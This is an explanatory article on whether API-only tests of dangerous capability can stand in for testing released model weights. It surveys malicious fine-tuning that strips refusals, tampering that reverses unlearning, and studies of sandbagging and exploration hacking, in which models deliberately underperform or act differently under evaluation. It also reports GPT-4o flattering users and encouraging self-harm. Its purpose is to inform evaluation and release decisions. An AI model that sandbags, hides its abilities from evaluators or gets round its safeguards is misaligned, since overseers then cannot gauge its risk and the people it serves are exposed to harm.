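# Whether API-only capability evaluations can stand in for testing released model weights

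## What interface tests and weight tests measure

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which takes a request and returns an answer.

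Some developers offer a model through their own API and publish the weights days or months later. This is a form of staged release, in which access widens in steps with a decision at each step. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners, then to API customers, and finally to the public as downloadable weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

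Before a release, developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. In an API-only evaluation, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot change or inspect the weights. In weight-level testing, the tester runs, retrains or inspects the weights directly. When a developer offers API access before releasing the weights, most early evidence comes from API-only evaluations, yet it informs a decision about the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release.

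### Training, fine-tuning and safeguards

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples or rewards. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, from reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights at any point, and one product name can refer to several checkpoints.

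Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. System-level safeguards (filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans) surround a hosted model and are not included in a download. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model, has system-level safeguards. Separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's description in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Redirecting a request does not change Fable 5's weights.

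### What a person with the weights can do

Someone who downloads a model can drop its external filters by not running them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this step trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but fine-tuning removes them too, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also add skills, for example by training the model on biology protocols or hacking exercises. Someone with the weights can also merge the model with another, remove parts of it, or alter its internal signals as it runs.

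Providers of closed models sell some of this as hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model through the provider's service without receiving the weights. Hosted fine-tuning offers fewer options. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what their researchers did with open models. Of the eight kinds of use it identifies, five require the weights, two (fine-tuning and examining internals) mostly require them, and only prompting works equally well without them. In its sample of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models.

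A provider can cap the number of requests to a model and read them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a local copy has no token limit beyond the owner's hardware, and that its use is hard or impossible to monitor. The owner can generate a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. Hardware is still a constraint. *Beyond Release* estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, in a reduced-precision format, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines in the cloud is often easier.

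Hosted models and released weights also differ in what can happen to them after testing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Anyone with a downloaded copy can also apply training techniques or tools that did not exist when the model was tested.

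### Five forms of access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places model access on a spectrum from internal company use to fully open release. Five points on that spectrum matter for testing a model before its weights are released.

| Form of access | What the tester gets | What can still keep the score down |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The product as customers see it | Filters, refusals, rate limits, lack of further training |
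| API with safeguards off | The same model without some or all external filters | Trained refusals, lack of further training |
| Helpful-only version | A version that the developer has trained to comply instead of refusing | Lack of further training in the dangerous subject |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training on the tester's own examples, on the provider's servers | Limits on data, method and length of training; no changes to internals |
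| Full weights | Freedom to run, train and alter the model | The tester's own skill, money and time |

An API with safeguards off is different from a helpful-only version, though the two are easy to confuse. In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described how it tests models with the providers' cyber classifiers disabled to assess their maximum cyber capability. Those models still had their trained dispositions. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's remark that they "were not helpful-only variants". If such a model answers a hard question badly, it may lack the skill or its training may dispose it to hold back, and a tester who sees only the answer has to work out which.

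In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a helpful-only model with the classifiers disabled, because this gives a better idea of the upper bound on dangerous capability. They class this as black-box access, since the tester still sends and reads text.

The table's order is approximate. Hosted fine-tuning can reveal less than a helpful-only version if the provider keeps its filters on or rejects training data that looks harmful. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who uses such a service as a step towards open weights has a reason to leave the training data unrestricted, because the aim at that stage is to see what people will later do with the weights.

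### The API score as a lower bound

What matters for a release is the best performance that a competent actor with a given budget can draw from the weights. Let *W* be the checkpoint, and let *b* be the actor's budget of money, skill, data and time. Let *M(b)* be the set of everything that such an actor can do with the model: every prompt, tool, training run and edit within reach. If *S(m, W)* is the average score on a test of dangerous capability when the actor applies method *m*, then the quantity of interest is

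*C(W, b)* = the maximum of *S(m, W)* over all *m* in *M(b)*.

In an API-only evaluation, a tester tries some prompts and tools and records a score *s*. If the API serves the same checkpoint *W* and the tester used nothing the actor lacks, the tester's method belongs to *M(b)*. Since *C(W, b)* is the maximum over *M(b)*, *s* ≤ *C(W, b)*. Sampling noise can break this bound, because one lucky run can score above the method's average.

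Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a stronger effort would draw from the same model, here *g* = *C(W, b)* − *s*. If *T* is the score at which the model becomes too dangerous to release, then release is justified only if

*s* + *g* < *T*.

Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and a model scores 45 through the API. If the gap between that score and what a capable actor can reach with the weights is 10, the actor can reach 55 and the release passes. If the gap is 20, the actor can reach 65 and the release fails. The API score is 45 in both cases, and repeating the test a hundred times would make that score more precise without showing whether the gap is 10 or 20. Estimating the gap requires other evidence, either from work on the weights themselves or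 from measured gaps in similar models.

An API-only result can be enough to stop a release, but permitting one also requires separate evidence of an upper limit on the gap, *g*. If the API score had been 62, the model would already be over the threshold, whatever the gap. A developer with good grounds to believe that the gap is at most 10 could clear a model with an API score below 50. If the limit were 20, the score would have to be below 40. Tse and colleagues recommend a margin of this kind. They would judge open-weight models by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and would set a lower danger threshold for the as-released capability of these models than for hosted ones.

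*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why tests of inputs and outputs yield only a lower bound, which is that nobody can search all the inputs. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe, so even an attacker confined to prompting may find something the tester missed. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from safety engineering, that a critical system should face stresses in testing at least as extreme as those it will meet in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, to bear several times the expected load. The equivalent for a language model is a test that alters its weights or internal signals.

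Strictly, weight-level testing raises the lower bound rather than supplying the missing upper bound, although Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". A tester who fine-tunes the model has tried one more member of *M(b)*, and a better attacker may find another that scores higher. The result is an upper bound only if the tester searched at least as well as any attacker could, so the description of the attacker deserves as much scrutiny as the score.

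*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states the general rule that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, though most disagreement will be about which modifications are feasible.

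Even when the concern is misuse by a lone amateur, the relevant budget *b* for open weights is closer to that of the most capable actor who is willing to share their work. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors on the scale of a model developer. These groups share their work, so once a professional team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it.

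The gap could be small. Wallace and colleagues did not expect their extra training to change general ability dramatically, since gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, though they did expect targeted gains in high-risk subjects. If developers routinely train their models close to the limit, a tester could learn nearly as much from a helpful-only version behind an API as from the weights. Finding out whether they do requires experiments that compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same model.

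### Was the tested model the released model?

The lower-bound argument holds only if the API serves the same checkpoint as the download. If the checkpoints differ, the API score measures a different model and sets no lower bound on the capabilities of the released weights.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how this can happen. In spring 2025 Meta entered a version of Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes LMArena's later statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder also reported that the standard version ranked 32nd by 12 April. In an interview excerpted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his team could easily tune a Maverick to rank near the top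 and that the released version had no such tuning. LMArena measures users' preferences, not dangerous capabilities, but a hacking test on the customized model would also have tested a different model from the one Meta released.

The tested checkpoint can differ slightly from the released one without any intent to mislead. Wallace and colleagues had every form of access, but they tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and warned that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the release version. Outside testers have more trouble knowing which model they are testing. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the model behind an API can change without notice and that an interface can hide extra layers around it. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager asked providers to make clear which model a researcher is using and to offer versions that stay fixed. Without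 that information and fixed versions, a tester has to take the developer's word that the tested and released checkpoints match.

Even when the checkpoints match, a hosted system can score higher than its weights would alone, because the provider may add tools that do not come with the download. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, which they play through a harness, the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this closed model's best score is 62.7% with a plain harness that works for any provider, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and compressing long conversations.

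How well such a result applies to downloadable weights depends on which parts of the hosted system the actor can rebuild. Storing a model's notes and summarising a long session take only ordinary programming, so a competent actor could probably reproduce them around a local copy. The higher score would then remain a reasonable lower bound on *C(W, b)*. The actor may be unable to reproduce a private search index or a second, undisclosed model. If the hosted score depends on one of those, *s* may exceed *C(W, b)*, and the API test would then overstate the danger of the downloadable weights.

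### How much more could be drawn from it?

More often the hosted score is too low. Refusals are the most obvious cause. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer, so the score doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge of the subject.

External filters have a similar effect and are harder to correct for afterwards. Independent testers ran into this with Claude Fable 5, whose API returned a refusal when classifiers flagged a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the tester could count the task as failed or let Opus 4.8 retry it. Either way, the score measures something other than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, recorded a fallback to Opus on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. The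 share is likely to be larger in tests of dangerous capability, because they concentrate on biology and cybersecurity, the subjects the filters target.

A weak harness can lower a model's score as much as a filter can. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a low score by its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two API settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the weights. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, and the harness was deliberately generic to make comparisons between providers fair. But that fairness doesn't matter in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will use whichever settings work. Better prompting and tools may therefore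 close part of the elicitation gap in an API-only evaluation without access to the weights. The evaluation still can't measure the rest, which only training or other modification can elicit.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A threshold of 60 on a test represents a real-world effect, usually uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. In another invented example, if novices complete 20 percent of a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 35 percent when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, defines its "High" level for biology in these terms, as meaningful help to novices that enables them to create known biological threats. Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, but most evaluations use question sets and simulated tasks as proxies,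 which adds uncertainty beyond that from the elicitation gap.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what available models and tools already pose. A model can give large uplift but add little marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. A fair comparison requires the same effort to bring out both models' capabilities. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned. They acknowledged that this underestimates the rivals, so the added risk of gpt-oss is overstated. Conversely, a developer who compares a new model's API score with an old model's best fine-tuned score makes the new release look safer than it is.

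Marginal risk also depends on a baseline that moves with every release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a substantial rise in overall risk. For example, if ten releases each scored three points above the last, the level would rise by 30 points, though no single step would look large to the people approving it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold.

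## Experiments comparing prompting with fine-tuning

The elicitation gap is hard to measure because nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model. Researchers therefore take a model whose ability they know, hide part of that ability, and test which methods recover it. If fine-tuning recovers an ability that prompting can't, an API-only evaluation of that model would have missed it.

### Password-locked models

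In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password. They did this by fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on example answers. These answers came from a strong source when the prompt contained the password and from a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters, when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an evaluator would record. The researchers tried to close the gap between the two scores without using the password.

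On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than the letter of a correct option. The recovery also usually spread beyond the problems used for training. Training on one category of mathematics problem restored the others, even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password. Training on a subject they had never locked recovered much less.

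The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. A tester who can't find excellent examples in a dangerous subject may therefore underestimate a model even with full access to its weights.

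Reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, where the locked model still occasionally produced a correct answer. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reward.

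These experiments show that fine-tuning works well when the model already has the ability, but they are a poor test of what prompting can achieve. Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make their models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and they advise against using the models to evaluate jailbreaks. The experiments also don't measure skills that fine-tuning adds. The right prompt could always unlock the hidden ability, so someone with only API access could in principle have found it.

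*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that an earlier paper, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities but adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity did not. Le and colleagues then tried a more precise change to the internal activity on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 94 to 101 percent of the difference between the locked and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did.

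*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its techniques require the weights, so an API-only evaluator can't use them. It also acknowledges that anyone with the weights can already recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely used elicitation method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

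### Suppressed biology knowledge

Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with much more determined prompting. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B. These methods are meant to remove a subject from a finished model while leaving the rest intact, and the subject here was biology with potential for misuse. The researchers saved versions at several stages of this training and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter the model's weights or internal signals.

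The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
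| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator with only an API would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, since the best of the five prompting attacks raised the score by only two points. Tampering raised it by 40 points, almost restoring the original score. The version trained with tamper attack resistance was the most resistant, but it had lost much of its general ability and its writing was often not fluent.

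The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AISI also supplied prompting attacks that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't always bring out a model's full capability, so a tester with the weights should still try prompting. All the models came from one small Llama model, and others may respond differently.

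The table's first row shows the result for an ordinary model, the original Llama, which had not undergone unlearning. Prompting raised its score by five points, and tampering raised it by one. The fine-tuning runs were long enough to undo suppression but too short to teach much biology. The large gaps in the other rows therefore measure how easily someone can reverse unlearning, and they don't imply that tampering would reveal another 40 points in every model.

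The result does apply directly, though, to a developer who suppresses a subject shortly before publishing the weights. A low API score afterwards is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. Che and colleagues note that the adversarial testing Meta reported doing on Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering. They did not study models whose developers had filtered the subject out of the training data from the start.

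### An auditing game with blind testers

The researchers in the experiments above knew that their models were hiding something. Real evaluators don't have that knowledge and must decide whether a poor result shows inability or sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a contest to test whether evaluators could tell the difference.

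A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama that the team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, though two had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that the red team had added to attract suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

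In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. Prompting misled the team most, because some honest models improved more than Cedar when given new prompts. The best evidence against Cedar came from probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and an API-only evaluator wouldn't have had access to them.

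The second phase allowed 80 person-hours and some fine-tuning. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration raised its scores sharply, and the blue team classified it correctly. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

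Detecting sandbagging remained difficult because training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a rise after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In Oak's case the password unlocked only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the red team's work. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removal is also more useful for deciding whether to release weights, because a malicious user benefits equally from the extra points whether the model was sandbagging or had never been trained on the task.

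The kind of training made a large difference. Training Oak on other tasks barely changed its hacking score, although the same approach worked on Cedar. This fits the password experiments, where training on one locked subject unlocked others but training on a subject that was never locked did little. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also did not raise any model's performance. This had worked in earlier studies, some of which used training examples closer to the test questions. A tester with the weights therefore still needs good examples from the subject being tested.

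The game had only ten models (including five from a practice round) and one blue team, so we can't use it to estimate how often evaluators would fail in practice. But it does show that a capable team can spend weeks of working time on prompts and transcripts and still pass a model that is hiding much of its ability.

### When elicitation can bound risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out what a developer would have to argue to treat an evaluation as an upper limit on risk. It separates the worry that a person might get more out of the model than the testers did from the worry that the model might behave more dangerously in use than it did under test.

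Addressing the first worry requires comparing the red team with the attackers. If a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more labour and skill than the likely pool of lone attackers, its results are a reasonable upper limit on what those attackers could achieve. The second worry is about the model, and Redwood describes two methods for dealing with it, each with its own supporting argument.

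One method is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer lists the reasons why a model might underperform, such as reluctance to do harm, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging. Training the model to comply should remove any behaviour that appears across many tasks, such as a general reluctance to do harm, because it will also appear during that training. That leaves sandbagging on a few important tests, which the developer has to argue separately is unlikely. The evidence might be that the model can't come up with such a strategy when asked, or that its scores follow the usual pattern across model sizes and levels of difficulty.

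The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. The developer argues that a model which underperforms on the test would also underperform on the training tasks, where training would penalise and remove the behaviour. Redwood points out that this can fail, for example because the training and test tasks differ enough for the model to hold back only on the test, or because human examples are worse than what the model could do in its own way. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so teaching them to work like people might make them worse.

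The argument for the helpful-only version is the more encouraging one for API-only evaluation. Redwood Research thought that prompting a helpful-only version would be enough, because the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. That judgement has become harder to rely on. Taylor and colleagues cite later studies in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation or adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker model, though they doubt that current models could reliably escape detection without special training. In their own game, training against refusals did not remove Oak's narrow weakness.

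Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a model's full capabilities. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning did so on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on other tasks, although monitoring could detect them. A developer who uses either prompting or fine-tuning needs some evidence about whether the particular model would hold back.

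Open weights also undermine the comparison between a red team and outside researchers. Redwood's argument assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The developer of a hosted model can approximate this by repeating the evaluation as new techniques appear and restricting access if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access, and Redwood doubts that any red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

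### Whether hidden abilities resemble ordinary ones

In the experiments with hidden abilities, the researchers created the weaknesses themselves, so the results may not generalize. Fine-tuning may be good at removing a simple switch like a password, but a model that does badly for some other reason might be much harder to improve, or might have no hidden ability to uncover.

Several results support the objection. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked some very small models from the start of training instead of at the end, those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. They also note that they had trained most of their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring back. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produce sandbagging with a different internal signature, so a method that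 works on one kind may miss another.

Redwood replies that the cause of a weakness shouldn't matter much for fine-tuning. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough to teach it, just as a few are enough to stop a model refusing. Fine-tuning has so far worked against passwords, unlearning and imitation of a weaker model, and this variety makes the reply somewhat more convincing, although all of these weaknesses were added on purpose.

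The objection is strongest when these experiments are used to estimate the gap between prompting and fine-tuning in an ordinary model. They prove that prompted tests can miss a large gap, but a researcher who hides 40 points of performance and then recovers them learns nothing about how much fine-tuning would add to an unmodified model. The objection is much weaker for open-weight models that developers trained to refuse or forget dangerous material, because that suppression is also deliberate.

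### Improvement after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much ordinary models improve when people work on them after training. It reviews published techniques for tools, prompting, agents, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Because scores on different tests aren't comparable, it converts each gain into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute *C* and then improved by some technique performs as well as an unimproved model trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*.

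Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning helped more on those tests than a twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training.

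Most of the techniques the researchers examined improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures are rough, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own and many of the estimates are only lower bounds. A large gain on one kind of task also may not carry over to others.

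An API-only evaluator can get some of these gains. Showing the model solved examples or asking it to reason step by step requires no training, and Davidson and colleagues credit each with a gain of more than ninefold on some tests. But an evaluator can only use techniques that exist at the time of the test. As researchers publish new methods and computing gets cheaper, *M(b)*, the set of things an actor with budget *b* can do with the weights, keeps growing. Even if the weights *W* never change, the best achievable score, *C(W, b)*, can therefore rise for years.

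Other companies' progress can also increase an open model's harmful abilities. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of stronger hosted models can do this, even when those models are well protected. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer" below the danger threshold, similar to the margin Tse and colleagues propose. For open weights, the buffer has to cover future improvements as well as anything the testers missed.

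### Whether a higher score means more help

Unlike these experiments, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, and did so in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

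In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This difference was not significant. The language-model group did better at growing cells, at 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

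The trial had less statistical power than its designers wanted. They had expected completion rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore makes a very large effect less likely for these users and models, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

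The same models scored well on written biology tests, but this had not led to much practical success. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some of the difficulty was physical skill, which better answers may not provide.

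A developer can't determine from an elicitation gap alone how much fine-tuning increases uplift. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a biology test from 45 to 65. That is a real increase in what the weights can do, but the added uplift depends on the user and on which part of the work was holding them back. An expert might benefit from the extra knowledge, while a novice might still be unable to do the lab work.

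A developer who is about to publish weights can't take reassurance from the trial, either. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, which Wallace and colleagues tried to measure for gpt-oss. They also note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The participants used general-purpose hosted models from mid-2025 that had not been fine-tuned for laboratory work, so the trial doesn't show how much more a fine-tuned model would have helped them.

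## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

Experiments on locked and suppressed models can't show how much fine-tuning adds to a model that nobody has deliberately weakened. OpenAI measured this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They note that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates apply only to the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it.

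### The simulated attacker

The study assumes an attacker who has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which the attacker could afford. This estimate excludes the experiments that precede a successful training run, but it suggests that the attacker is limited mainly by expertise rather than money.

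The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks held steady. The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI trained the biology version on questions about biology and laboratory practice, and taught it to search the web as it reasoned. In early experiments, the model trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3, one of its closed models, to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

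OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The model had a web browser and a terminal with hacking tools. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The first has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The second is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In the third, ProtocolQA, the model is given a failed experiment and must identify what was wrong with the protocol, which comes from published work. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, has similar questions about 52 protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory experience and that are not available online.

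The table's scores are percentages from a machine-written online summary of Wallace and colleagues' charts. Each training step includes the steps to its left. The o3 scores are for a helpful-only version with web browsing. The last column gives the best score among DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open-weight models of the time, all tested without browsing or fine-tuning.

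| Test | Before fine-tuning | Refusals removed | Web browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best open rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

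Small differences in the table may be unreliable. For example, o3 is ahead of fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge in the table, but gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper's text.

A tester who sent the long-form questions to the released model through an API would have scored it at zero, while the fine-tuned model reached 71.5. On the other three tests, which rarely triggered refusals, the whole procedure raised scores by 1.7 to 7.7 points.

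Most of what the API score missed came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, not from the biology training. With those two changes, the model was within five points of its final score on every test. A tester with a helpful-only version and a browser could probably have come close to the final scores without access to the weights. The main uncertainty is how much the model gained from OpenAI's extra training in how to browse, which an API tester could not have reproduced.

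The rival models also refused some of the long-form questions, and Wallace and colleagues got around those refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. Both methods also work through an API, so an API-only evaluation could have avoided the zero score.

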